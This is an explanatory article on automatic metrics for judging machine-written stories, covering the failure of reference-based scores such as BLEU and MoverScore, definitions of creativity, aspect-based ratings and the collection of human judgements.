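# Trained metrics for judging machine-written stories and other creative text

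## Why comparison with a reference text fails for stories

Automatic story evaluation means scoring stories with a computer program, called a metric, instead of human readers. Researchers who build story-writing systems want these scores because they change their systems often and human readers are slow and expensive. Most of the research covers short fiction in English, so its findings may not apply to novels or other languages.

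Reference-based metrics work badly for stories. They score a machine's text by how closely it matches a model answer, called the reference. The approach came from machine translation, where it works tolerably well. The reasons it fails for stories shaped later metrics.

### How BLEU scores a translation

The best-known reference-based metric is BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy". Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced it in *BLEU* (2002), assuming that a machine translation is better the more it resembles what a professional translator would write. They measured resemblance by counting shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words.

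BLEU starts with single words. The basic score is the number of words in the machine's sentence (the candidate) that also occur in a human translation (the reference), divided by the candidate's length. This alone would give the candidate "the the the the the the the" a perfect score against the reference "The cat is on the mat". BLEU therefore clips each word's count to the maximum number of times the word occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the candidate scores 2/7. BLEU then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words.

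In one of the paper's worked examples, a good translation of a Chinese sentence matches three references on 17 of its 18 words and 10 of its 17 word pairs. A garbled translation of the same sentence matches on 8 of 14 words and only 1 of 13 pairs. The full score combines the four precisions:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

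Here $p_n$ is the clipped precision for runs of n words, $c$ is the length of the candidate text and $r$ is the length of the reference. BP is a brevity penalty. Without it, the two-word candidate "of the" could score perfectly against almost any long English sentence. The score lies between 0 and 1.

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on three translation programs and two human translators. Its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of ten native English speakers. But that correlation is across five averages, each taken over many sentences. Papineni and colleagues warned that the score can be badly wrong on a single sentence. A system that writes "East Asian economy" scores much lower if every reference reads "economy of East Asia". Even a human translator scored only 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four.

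Even in translation, a sentence can have several correct versions, but they differ mostly in wording because the source sentence fixes their meaning. Extra references cover more of the possible wordings, and averaging over a large test set reduces the effect of much of the remaining variation.

### One prompt, many stories

A story prompt determines very little of the story. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) contrasted stories with translation in this respect. They judged BLEU and ROUGE, a similar overlap score for summaries, "not useful" for stories because the system is not meant to reproduce one specific story. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem because one input has many good outputs. These can differ in plot and characters as well as in words, so a handful of references cannot cover them.

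Fan and colleagues' WritingPrompts collection holds 303,358 stories from a Reddit forum where some users post a premise and others answer it with a story. The stories average about 734 words. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) reports an average of 2.8 stories per prompt in the training portion. Writers need not follow every requirement of a prompt, and two stories that answer the same prompt need not have any events in common.

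ROCStories is the other collection that recurs in this research. To build it, Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues paid online workers to write five-sentence stories about everyday events, and accepted 49,255 for the first release (*A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, 2016). Each sentence could have at most 70 characters. Each story needed a clear beginning and ending with something happening in between, and it had to be realistic. The instructions rejected a story in which a kitten beats a puppy at basketball but accepted the same story about Bill and Sam. Mostafazadeh and colleagues wanted logically connected events and said they did not care how entertaining the stories were. A metric that does well on ROCStories has therefore shown that it can tell sense from nonsense in very short texts, but not that it can recognise good fiction.

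### Jack at the bar

An example from ROCStories shows the one-to-many problem. *UNION* (Guan and Huang, 2020) compares three machine-written continuations of the opening sentence "Jack was at the bar" with the human one. In the human version, Jack finds a phone on the floor, it rings, and he returns it to the owner's friends.

| Continuation | Reasonable? | BLEU | MoverScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Jack finds a phone and hands it to the bartender | Yes | 0.29 | 0.49 |
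| 2. Jack has a drinking problem, passes out and wakes to find money gone | Yes | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 3. Jack plans to "get drunk and get drunk", is told to leave, starts drinking, and police appear | No | 0.20 | 0.35 |

BLEU scores the second continuation, a perfectly good story about drinking, below the third, which makes no sense. The third happens to share the phrases "he was going to" and "on the way" with the human version, while the second shares no phrase longer than two words. The first does well because, like the human version, it is about a phone on a floor.

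An obvious repair is to compare meanings instead of words, and the last column of the table comes from a metric of that kind. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, used embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each word in its context. Words with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "boat" lies close to "canoe". MoverScore treats each text as a pile of such word meanings and finds the cheapest way to turn one pile into the other:

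$$\min_F \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} F_{ij}$$

Every word has a fixed weight, larger for rarer words. $C_{ij}$ is the distance between word i of the candidate and word j of the reference, and $F_{ij}$ is the weight moved from one to the other. The moves must use up all the weight in both texts. The lower the sum of $C_{ij}F_{ij}$ over all word pairs, the higher the score.

MoverScore was an advance for translation. Its correlation with human ratings of individual sentences averaged 0.743 across seven languages translated into English, against 0.610 for METEOR++, a more elaborate word-matching metric. In the Jack example, however, it scores the nonsense above the sensible story, 0.35 to 0.27, as BLEU does.

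Better embeddings would not fix this, because similarity to the reference is the wrong thing to measure. Zhao and colleagues designed the metric to give a perfect score to a text that conveys the same meaning as the reference, and to deduct marks for any departure. A story about a drunk who loses his money does depart from a story about a lost phone, so the lower score is an accurate measure of similarity.

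Guan and Huang give further examples. Two versions of one story begin with a man joining a volunteer fire department. In the human-written version he trains and later saves a life, while in the machine-written version he gives water to a thirsty homeless man. All seven human judges found the machine's story reasonable, but its MoverScore, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.34. Another machine-written story ended "We had a great time. We had a great time." No judge found it reasonable, but it scored higher, at 0.44.

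### Measuring agreement with readers

Hand-picked examples can show that a metric fails, but not how often. To measure that, researchers score many stories with the metric, collect human judgements of the same stories, and compute how well the two agree. For example, if a reader ranks four stories from best to worst as A, B, C, D and a metric ranks them A, D, B, C, the two rankings differ only in where they place D.

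| Story | Reader's rank | Metric's rank | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Rank correlation expresses how similar the two orders are, from 1 (identical) through 0 (no relation) to -1 (exactly reversed). It comes in two common versions. Spearman's rho uses the squared differences, which add up to 6 here. For n stories without ties the formula is

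$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{36}{60} = 0.4$$

Kendall's tau compares the stories in pairs instead. Four stories make six pairs. The metric orders four of the pairs as the reader does and reverses the other two, because it puts D above both B and C. Tau is the number of matching pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total, which is (4 - 2)/6, or about 0.33.

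Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the metric gives the higher score to the text people preferred. In this example it is 4/6, or 67%, and guessing would give 50%. Researchers mostly compute it on preference pairs, each made up of two texts for the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. The Jack example contains two pairs with a clear winner, since continuations 1 and 2 should both score higher than continuation 3. BLEU and MoverScore each rank one of the two pairs correctly, which is the same accuracy as guessing.

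The translation correlations of 0.99 and 0.743 use a different measure, Pearson's r, which shows how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line. It also ranges from -1 to 1.

### How large the failure is

Guan and Huang ran this kind of test on 400 machine-written stories based on ROCStories and 200 based on WritingPrompts, the latter cut to about 200 words. Seven people marked each story as reasonable or not, and the story's rating was the average of their marks. BLEU's Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.03 on ROCStories and 0.09 on WritingPrompts. MoverScore's was about 0.15 on both. Of these four correlations, only MoverScore's on ROCStories was statistically significant at the study's threshold.

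BLEU's 0.03 for stories can't be compared fairly with its 0.99 for translation, because the first figure is for single stories and the second is for averages over whole systems. MoverScore allows a fairer comparison because both of its figures are for single texts. Its Pearson correlation drops from 0.743 for translated sentences to 0.15 for ROCStories.

The errors are also worse for better stories. When Guan and Huang reweighted their ROCStories sample towards better stories, MoverScore's agreement with the judges fell. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar problem in translation, where bad translations correctly got low word-overlap scores, but so did good ones. So reference-based metrics are likely to become less useful as machine-written stories improve.

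A later survey, *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (Yang and Jin, 2024), also reports that BLEU and ROUGE have very low correlations with human ratings on a benchmark of machine-written stories. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) adds that newer neural metrics such as BERTScore, a close relative of MoverScore, still perform poorly on stories.

A reference can apparently still help a metric that has been trained to use one. Yang and Jin found that COMET22 and UniEval, two metrics that use a reference and were trained on human judgements, correlated well with human ratings of short stories. For longer stories, they suggest comparing plots instead of full texts.

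The evidence hardest to reconcile with the case against BLEU comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025). They took about 900 pairs of chatbot answers to general requests, each with a user's preference, and had strong language models write the references. With five such references, BLEU picked the preferred answer 74.2% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer gave 65.1%, and two large models trained to predict preferences did only a few points better than BLEU. Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the reference, falling to 60.9% with a single reference from a very small model.

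This result shows that it was wrong to dismiss BLEU for every task, but not that BLEU works for stories. Chang and colleagues attribute the agreement to facts and formatting. In one of their examples, a user asks for the world's population in 2000 in two languages, and the answer with the right figure and headings scores higher on BLEU, but a story prompt has no right figure to match. They did find that BLEU came closest to the preference models on writing and coding requests, although "writing" there covers much more than fiction.

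### What can replace the reference

In *What is Wrong with Language Models that Can Not Tell a Story?*, Yamshchikov and Tikhonov (2022) sorted the evaluation methods from a review of 23 text-generation papers into five groups and concluded that none was both fully automatic and applicable to narrative. That was too sweeping, since Guan and Huang had published an automatic story metric two years earlier, but it was a fair description of common practice, in which researchers rarely measured coherence and novelty rigorously.

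The alternatives fall into four broad designs. The simplest keeps a fixed formula but drops the reference text, for example by counting repeated phrases or measuring how predictable the words are. Dropping the reference does not help much by itself. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared seven such scores with human ratings of 200 stories based on WritingPrompts premises, half written by people and half by language models. Most rank correlations were between -0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with readers' ratings of creativity.

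A second design is a model trained on examples of good and bad stories. People may rate the examples, or researchers may make the bad ones by damaging good ones, as Guan and Huang did for UNION. UNION correctly scores the three Jack continuations 1.00, 1.00 and 0.00. A third design, the reward model, learns from preference pairs or ratings to score texts or choose between them. Developers often use reward models to train text generators.

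Both of these are trained metrics, models that researchers have fitted to data so that they output a quality score or choose between texts. MoverScore contains a neural network but is not a trained metric, because nobody fitted it to examples of quality.

The fourth design, the language-model judge, needs no special training. A researcher asks a general language model to rate a story or compare two. According to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), such judges generally agree with people more than BLEU and BERTScore do, but the agreement is still only low to moderate. They are much better at ranking whole story-writing systems than at judging individual stories. For example, the judge that Tutone and colleagues tested gave the human-written stories creativity scores that had a Kendall correlation of 0.23 with those of human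 readers.

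## What a metric for creative text has to measure

A metric trained on creativity ratings can at best learn what the raters took creativity to mean, and researchers have given raters very different instructions. In *How to predict creativity ratings from written narratives* (2026), four raters judged how emotive and vivid each story was and how creatively the writer had used three prompt words. Those instructions did not require raters to consider whether the plot was new.

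### Creativity as two or three requirements

*Creativity in AI*, a 2024 survey by Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, notes that more than a hundred definitions of creativity exist, but that most researchers start from what Runco and Jaeger (2012) called the standard definition, which requires originality and effectiveness. Originality is not enough by itself, because a random process can produce original nonsense.

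Effectiveness is harder to define for a story than for a tool. Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that a minimally useful story is relevant, coherent and meaningful. On that reading, coherence is part of creativity, and a metric that ignores it measures only originality.

The philosopher Margaret Boden adds surprise as a third requirement. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2021) quotes her definition of creativity as the ability to generate ideas or artifacts that are "new, surprising and valuable". Surprise depends on what the reader expected, whereas novelty depends on how a work compares with other works. A whodunit that borrows a famous twist can therefore surprise a reader who has never met it. Conversely, *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (Simonton, 2012) gives the example of a paranoid conspiracy theory, which may be new but is not very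 surprising once the listener knows the delusion behind it.

Surprise alone is also a poor sign of quality. In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), readers rated real stories well above machine-generated ones for coherence and enjoyment, but surprise did not clearly separate the two groups, possibly because badly constructed stories are surprising too.

Value is the most disputed requirement. Audiences recognised the value of Bach's and Van Gogh's work long after their deaths, and in the visual arts novelty is sometimes the whole value of a work. Some theorists would therefore drop value from the definition of creativity. Robert Weisberg, for example, defines creativity as intentional novelty. His definition doesn't help a metric, which has only the finished text and needs some test of value to distinguish an inventive story from a random one.

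In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied the two-part definition to single expressions. They had 26 professional writers mark expressions in passages by people and by language models, and counted an expression as creative only if a writer found it novel, sensible by itself and fitting in its context. "He tended at cloud finger" would fail because it makes no sense by itself. Saakyan and colleagues also measured how rare each expression's wording was in the models' training text. When writers judged expressions from the rarest quarter, they did not find them creative about 91% of the time.

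That figure makes rarity look like a worse indicator of creativity than it is, because the writers marked only 7% of all expressions as novel. The odds that an expression was creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation of rarity. But a quarter of the creative expressions used wording that was more common than average. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for showing the narrator's emotional disconnection.

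### Novelty needs a comparison set

Novelty is how far a text departs from a specified set of other texts, so choosing a different set can completely change the result. One WritingPrompts premise imagines an afterlife in which an exterminator must fight every insect he ever killed. Any story written to it is novel compared with ROCStories, whose rules required realistic events. Other replies to the same prompt share its premise, so compared with them, only the writer's treatment of it can be novel.

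Boden distinguishes personal creativity, where an idea is new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, where nobody has had it before. No metric can check a text against everything ever written, so researchers compare it with a limited collection. *LLM Review* (2026) measures the novelty of science fiction stories against 1,003 classic novels in the genre. A story full of smartphones would probably score somewhat higher on that measure just because it was written later. The Creativity Index, which Tutone and colleagues tested, instead searches for a text's phrases in about 1.4 trillion tokens (words and word pieces), mostly from the web. Scores from the two methods can't be compared with each other.

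Human ratings have the same problem, though it is less visible. Tutone and colleagues asked readers whether a story's core idea was "fresh and new". The answer depends on what each reader has read, so two readers can disagree without either being wrong.

### Several meanings of coherence

Coherence is, broadly, how well the events, characters and statements of a text fit together. Yang and Jin divide it into cohesion (sentences link to each other), consistency (later sentences agree with earlier ones) and implicit relevance (the story keeps to its topic). These can come apart even in two or three sentences:

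- "Tom sold his car. The car was red. Red is the colour of Mars." The sentences link up and nothing contradicts anything, but the topic drifts.
- "Tom sold his only car. The next day he drove it to work as usual." The sentences link up and keep to the topic, but they don't agree.

A rater who cares about links will pass the second text as well as the first, but one who cares about logic will fail it. Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, left this choice to their raters by defining coherence as how much the story makes sense. The raters' averaged coherence scores had a reliability of only 0.29, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.56 for story complexity. The vague definition may partly explain the low reliability, although the estimate for coherence is uncertain (0.10 to 0.48).

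Researchers use "fluency" to mean different things. Tutone and colleagues have no coherence rating, and include the logical flow of ideas in fluency, together with grammar. For Yang and Jin, fluency is the quality of individual sentences, and raters of coherence usually ignore grammar. *CLIN* (2026), a study of short Persian literary texts by Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, defines fluency as the diversity of ideas. So if a metric trained on one team's labels doesn't match another team's labels of the same name, the metric isn't necessarily wrong.

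### Lists of aspects

An aspect is one quality that raters score separately. HANNA is a collection of 1,056 human and machine stories based on WritingPrompts. Chhun and colleagues chose six aspects for it, drawing mainly on social science research into what makes a good story. Tutone and colleagues took eleven aspects from theories of creativity.

| Quality | Chhun and colleagues | Tutone and colleagues |
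|---|---|---|
| Fit to the prompt | Relevance: how well does the story match its prompt? | Usefulness: is it a valid response to the prompt? |
| Sense | Coherence: how much does it make sense? | Fluency: does it read naturally, with ideas flowing logically? |
| Newness | None | Novelty: is the core idea fresh? Originality: does the approach avoid clichés? |
| Surprise | Surprise: how surprising was the end? | Surprise: does the story take an unexpected turn? |
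| Emotion | Empathy: how well did you understand the character's emotions? | Part of value |
| Appeal | Engagement: how much did you engage with the story? | Effectiveness: does it entertain and satisfy the prompt? Value: is it enriching, interesting or moving? |
| Detail | Complexity: how elaborate is it? | Elaboration: does it develop the idea with vivid detail? |
| Voice | None | Authenticity: does it seem heartfelt and personal? |
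| Range | None | Flexibility: does it connect different ideas or viewpoints? |
| The whole | None | Creativity: does it have a "wow factor"? |

Some lists of criteria are shorter. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) uses usefulness, originality and surprise, which are close to Boden's criteria, and adds an overall score. Modarres and colleagues use originality, fluency, elaboration, emotion, attractiveness and overall creativity.

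In their survey, Yang and Jin found twelve common aspects of story quality across the field, including relevance, clarity, common sense and character development. They regard character development, interestingness, empathy and surprise as the most dependent on personal taste. Novelty is not among the twelve, and the nearest aspect is diversity, meaning how much one model's stories differ from each other.

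Yang and Jin list nine collections of human story judgements. Six cover coherence and two cover surprise, but none has a separate rating for novelty. A metric trained on these collections therefore has many coherence ratings to learn from, but almost no evidence of what raters consider new.

This matters because newness seems central to what people mean by creative. In the Persian study, overall creativity had a Spearman correlation of 0.58 with originality, but only 0.29 with fluency and 0.25 with elaboration. Tutone and colleagues found a similar pattern in readers' judgments of stories, where novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity tracked overall creativity most closely.

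### The Kyoto reader study

Most of these studies collected ratings of existing texts, in which good qualities tend to occur together. *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (Sathya, Huang and Cheng, 2026) tried to separate these qualities. It divided story creativity into four components and eleven sub-components, and readers rated one statement for each sub-component on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Component | What the statements covered | Cronbach's alpha |
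|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Fresh vocabulary; a fresh plot or premise for the topic; unexpected turns | 0.76 |
| Value | A logical sequence of events; beautiful style; wanting to keep reading | 0.80 |
| Adherence | Keeping to the topic; capturing the given tone | 0.69 |
| Resonance | A specific emotion; a meaningful perspective; a personal connection with the characters | 0.82 |

Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the answers within a component rise and fall together. Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.70, so adherence falls just short. The averages for value leave out the wish to keep reading.

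Sathya and colleagues used a method they call Spike Prompting to make stories that were strong in one component and weak in others. They told the language model Gemini 3 Pro to push one component as far as it could and sacrifice whatever was necessary. Each component had its own tone: surreal for novelty, clinical for adherence, melancholic for resonance and witty for value. The four components and three topics gave twelve stories of about 400 words each. One topic was a lone worker in a Japanese convenience store at 3 a.m. In the surreal version, the coffee cans melt and drip time, while the clinical version records the worker's heart rate rising from 58 to 72 beats per minute when the door chimes.

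The 115 readers were native English speakers recruited online. Each read one story, and each story had between 8 and 11 readers. They first rated how much they enjoyed the story and how creative it was, then answered the eleven detailed questions, then rated its creativity again "after reflection". The average component scores follow, with the intended target of each tone in bold.

| Component | Surreal stories | Witty stories | Clinical stories | Melancholic stories |
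|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | **5.29** | 4.70 | 4.46 | 4.59 |
| Value | 4.34 | **4.93** | 4.34 | 5.15 |
| Adherence | 5.10 | 5.48 | **5.95** | 5.88 |
| Resonance | 4.16 | 4.54 | 3.54 | **5.03** |

Sathya and colleagues conclude that the method isolated all four components, but the table supports this conclusion for only two. Surreal stories led on novelty by 0.59 points, and melancholic stories led on resonance by 0.49. Clinical stories led on adherence by just 0.07, and witty stories scored lower on value than melancholic stories.

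The main claim is that readers judge creativity hierarchically, so that some components matter only when others are present. The evidence comes from decision trees, which predict a rating through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether resonance is above a certain level. The trees explained more than 72% of the variation in ratings. For first impressions, resonance mattered most, and novelty added little unless the story had moved the reader. After reflection, novelty mattered most, and adherence, which had played no part in first impressions, also affected the ratings.

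The order of splits in a tree shows which components best predict ratings, though, not necessarily the order in which readers consider them. The same study's linear regression also ranks the components differently. In the regression, resonance (31%) and value (30%) carried the most weight at first, while after reflection the order was value (37%), novelty (27%) and resonance (22%). In both analyses, novelty gains weight after reflection and resonance loses it, but the component with the most weight after reflection differs, so the hierarchy is a hypothesis that needs testing in a larger study.

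The ratings changed only a little. Ratings of clinical stories rose by 0.30 points on reflection and those of melancholic stories fell by 0.21, with about 29 readers for each tone. Sathya and colleagues suggest that analysis helps readers appreciate technical difficulty and weakens the emotional effect. The study cannot show that reflection caused the changes, because it had no group that rated the stories twice without answering the detailed questions in between. Readers also learned from those questions what to look for.

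Sathya and colleagues measured agreement by the spread of ratings for each story and gave no standard agreement coefficient. Stories with higher average creativity had a smaller spread, with a correlation of -0.71 for first ratings and -0.74 after reflection. Readers largely agreed about stories that averaged above 5.5, but an average around 4.5 often meant that some liked the story and others didn't. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because a story can average close to 7 only if nearly everyone rates it highly. The disagreement behind middling averages is still a good reason to report the spread with the average.

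Creativity and enjoyment also depended on different things. A sense of connection with the characters was the strongest predictor of enjoyment, with 20.8% of the weight, but accounted for less than 1% of the weight for creativity. Fresh vocabulary had 17.6% of the weight for creativity after reflection and 4.5% for enjoyment. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from eleven overlapping questions and 115 people, but the contrast is large. A metric trained on ratings of creativity may therefore be a poor guide to which stories people enjoy.

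### Combining aspects into one score

Developers often want a single number, and the obvious way to get one is to average a story's ratings across aspects. On a scale from 1 to 5, a story rated 5 for coherence and 1 for novelty has the same average as a story rated 3 for both, but multiplying the ratings gives the first story 5 and the second 9.

| Rule | Story A (5, 1) | Story B (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
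| Average | 3 | 3 |
| Product | 5 | 9 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 2.24 | 3 |
| Geometric mean, 70% of the weight on coherence | 3.09 | 3 |

In an average, a point of coherence always counts as much as a point of novelty, so strength in one makes up for weakness in the other. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) adds up the passes on 14 yes-or-no questions, so a pass on one question likewise makes up for a failure on another. In a product, the higher one quality is, the more an extra point of the other adds. One extra point of novelty would raise story A's product by 5 but story B's by only 3.

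Simonton argues for multiplying novelty, utility and surprise because his definition of creativity, adapted from the US Patent Office's criteria for inventions, requires all three. Adding them would give a reinvented wheel a good score for usefulness alone, and an aeroplane made of cinder blocks a good score for originality alone. Multiplying them gives both a score of zero.

Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, accept this argument but object that multiplying pushes scores down. On a scale from 0 to 1, a work rated 0.5 for both originality and utility gets only 0.25. They propose a weighted geometric mean, which for two aspects is

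$$C = x_1^{\alpha} \, x_2^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the aspect scores and $\alpha$ is the weight on the first. Two scores of 0.5 now give 0.5, and a zero on either aspect still gives zero. With equal weights, this formula always ranks stories in the same order as the product, so rank correlation and pairwise accuracy don't change. Unequal weights can change the order. Kim and Runco mention that a culture might prefer a 70/30 split in favour of utility, and giving coherence a weight of 0.7 and novelty 0.3 puts story A ahead.

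That result depends on where the scale starts. Simonton's rule and Kim and Runco's rule both need a true zero, a score that means the quality is completely absent, but rating scales usually start at 1. If the same ratings run from 0 to 4, story A becomes (4, 0) and scores zero under every multiplicative rule, whatever the weights. The average still gives a tie. Anyone who multiplies ratings has to decide whether the lowest mark for novelty means "poor" or "none at all".

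Kim and Runco derive their formula from the definition of creativity and do not test it on readers' ratings of stories. The Kyoto result that novelty adds little without emotional engagement fits multiplying scores better than averaging them, but it comes from only twelve stories. A researcher can also avoid the formula by asking for an overall score, as *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* does, with an instruction that this score is not a simple average. The rater's weights are then unknown, and the Kyoto study suggests that they change when the rater stops to think.

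The alternative is to report a profile, with a separate score for each aspect. A profile adds more information when the aspects are less correlated. In HANNA, coherence and engagement had a Kendall correlation of 0.62, so stories that ranked high on one usually ranked high on the other. Relevance and surprise had a correlation of only 0.16, so a reader can't tell from a combined score whether a story ignored its prompt or just had a predictable ending.

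Profiles are most useful to someone improving a story-writing system, because they show that story A needs a new idea and story B needs work on everything. Readers with different priorities can also apply their own weights to the aspects. But a program that picks one draft out of several needs a single ranking, so it has to weigh the aspects, and its developer should state the rule it uses.

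## Obtaining human judgements of stories

A trained metric learns from human judgements, and judgements of stories are scarce because someone has to read each story to the end. An average WritingPrompts story takes about three minutes to read, not counting the time spent answering questions about it. Researchers also want several readers per story, since one person's opinion is a poor predictor of another's.

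The price depends mainly on who reads the text. *In BLOOM* (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, 0.44 Canadian dollars to rate a set of Chinese song lyrics, which took about two minutes. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) paid Mechanical Turk workers $2 to score all the stories that several text generators had written for one prompt. Experts cost far more. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid writers, lecturers and literary agents $80 to assess four stories of about 1,400 words each, which took 2 to 2.5 hours. At that rate, three expert opinions on each of 1,000 stories would cost $60,000.

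Many researchers therefore make do with few readers. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites an earlier review in which 39% of papers used one to five evaluators. A more recent study, *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026), had only 20 people compare two ChatGPT-4o stories with one by the novelist Alberto Moravia.

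Giving each reader more to judge can make their judgements less accurate. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that people got worse at telling human from machine-written news after about 30 judgements. But their 1,054 participants made only about two judgements each on average, so this finding must be based on the few who made many more.

### Crowd workers and teachers

Cheap ratings are useless if the raters don't read the text. *COMPASS* (2022) describes an experiment by Ippolito and colleagues in which Mechanical Turk workers judged sentences written to fill gaps in stories. One of the 11 questions was planted to check whether the workers were paying attention, and they did little better than chance on it.

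Researchers now routinely include such checks. The raters in *In BLOOM* first had to summarise the lyrics, and later had to pick "I can read Chinese" from a list of otherwise negative options. The researchers threw out the answers of anyone who failed either check. Such checks remove people who click at random, but not people who read quickly and judge only surface features. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, crowd workers tend to judge a text by its form more than its content. This is a serious problem for stories, because a machine can write grammatical sentences that make no sense together.

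The best-known warning about crowd ratings of stories comes from a 2021 study by Karpinska and colleagues, in which Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers rated stories written by people and by a language model. As Chakrabarty and colleagues report, the workers struggled to tell the two kinds apart even after strict screening, while the teachers could. The workers did better when they saw a human-written text next to the machine's, so a rating depends partly on what else the rater has just read.

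The 2021 study's findings about models are out of date. Machine-written stories then had flaws that an attentive teacher would notice, so a rater who missed them was probably not paying attention. Current models write well enough that even careful readers often mistake their stories for human ones, so this mistake no longer shows that a rater is careless. Researchers need other evidence of attention, such as the summaries in *In BLOOM*.

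Researchers who pay crowd workers for human judgements may also now be getting a language model's judgements instead. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used language models to do their tasks.

### Amabile's consensual assessment technique

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed the consensual assessment technique for judging creative work. A researcher recruits experts in the field, such as poets for poems, and has them judge the works independently. The judges get no definition of creativity and no list of criteria. Their collective judgement is the measurement, on the theory that no test of creativity is more valid than agreement among experts in the field.

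Letting each judge apply the standard their field has taught them avoids disputes over whether creativity requires value or surprise. This method also suits real tasks such as writing a story, whereas many creativity tests ask for things like unusual uses of an object.

The technique requires identifying experts, which is hard in fiction because, as Chakrabarty and colleagues point out, the line between professional and amateur is unclear. Agreement among experts also shows only that they share a standard. Graduates of similar writing courses, for example, might agree because their teachers liked the same authors. An overall rating without reasons gives a metric little to learn from, since a low rating can mean a dull premise or a clumsy ending.

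Later research supports using experts for some judgements but not all. The teachers in Karpinska's study noticed things that crowd workers missed. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a 2020 study that recommended experts for judging whether a text is useful and free of repetition, but found crowd workers adequate for other qualities if researchers interpret the results carefully.

### The fourteen tests in *Art or Artifice?*

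Chakrabarty and colleagues used a panel of experts, as Amabile did, but gave the experts criteria. They first asked eight people, including professors of creative writing, novelists and a screenwriter, how they would measure creativity in a short story. These people proposed 126 measures, which the researchers grouped into 14 yes-or-no questions. The researchers sorted the questions under four headings from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a long-established test of creative ability: fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration.

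Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve of these had appeared in *The New Yorker*, by authors including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. For each one, three language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3) wrote a story from a one-sentence summary of its plot. The experts read the four stories in shuffled order without being told who wrote them, and three experts judged each story. They answered "yes" to the 14 questions as follows:

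| Test | Best model | *New Yorker* | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the parts form a unified, satisfying whole? | 56% | 92% | 0.27 |
| Is the pacing balanced? | 61% | 94% | 0.39 |
| Is there a good balance of scene and summary? | 58% | 92% | 0.27 |
| Is the use of metaphor, idiom or allusion sophisticated? | 36% | 89% | 0.37 |
| Does the ending feel earned? | 33% | 92% | 0.48 |
| Do inner life and outward action balance? | 36% | 92% | 0.32 |
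| Are different viewpoints convincing, even unlikeable ones? | 19% | 72% | 0.44 |
| Are the turns both surprising and appropriate? | 31% | 89% | 0.39 |
| Is the form original? | 8% | 64% | 0.41 |
| Is the story free of clichés? | 44% | 92% | 0.40 |
| Will a reader get an original idea from it? | 19% | 75% | 0.66 |
| Is the world believable to the senses? | 58% | 94% | 0.33 |
| Are the characters as complex as they should be? | 17% | 61% | 0.31 |
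| Is there a subtext? | 11% | 89% | 0.66 |

The *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the tests, compared with 30% for Claude's, 28% for GPT-4's and 9% for GPT-3.5's. The experts also ranked the four stories in each group and put the *New Yorker* story first 89% of the time.

These pass rates are for models from 2023 and don't measure how well current ones write. The comparison was also hard for the 2023 models, because it set their stories against published ones by leading authors. The models also had to expand their drafts, in up to 20 rounds, until they came within 200 words of the human story's length. A draft expanded this way may well have worse pacing than one planned at full length.

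Fleiss's kappa measures how much more often raters agree than they would by chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the first test, about half of all the answers were "yes", so two experts answering at random would have agreed about half the time. The kappa of 0.27 means they actually agreed about 64% of the time. On subtext, where the kappa was 0.66, they agreed about 87% of the time.

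Oddly, trained readers agree less about whether a story holds together than about whether it contains an original idea. One reason is probably the wording. Readers had to judge whether the parts form a "unified, engaging, and satisfying whole", and a story can easily be unified without being engaging. Another reason is that the gap between human and machine stories was much wider for subtext than for unity, and raters agree more easily when the stories are far apart.

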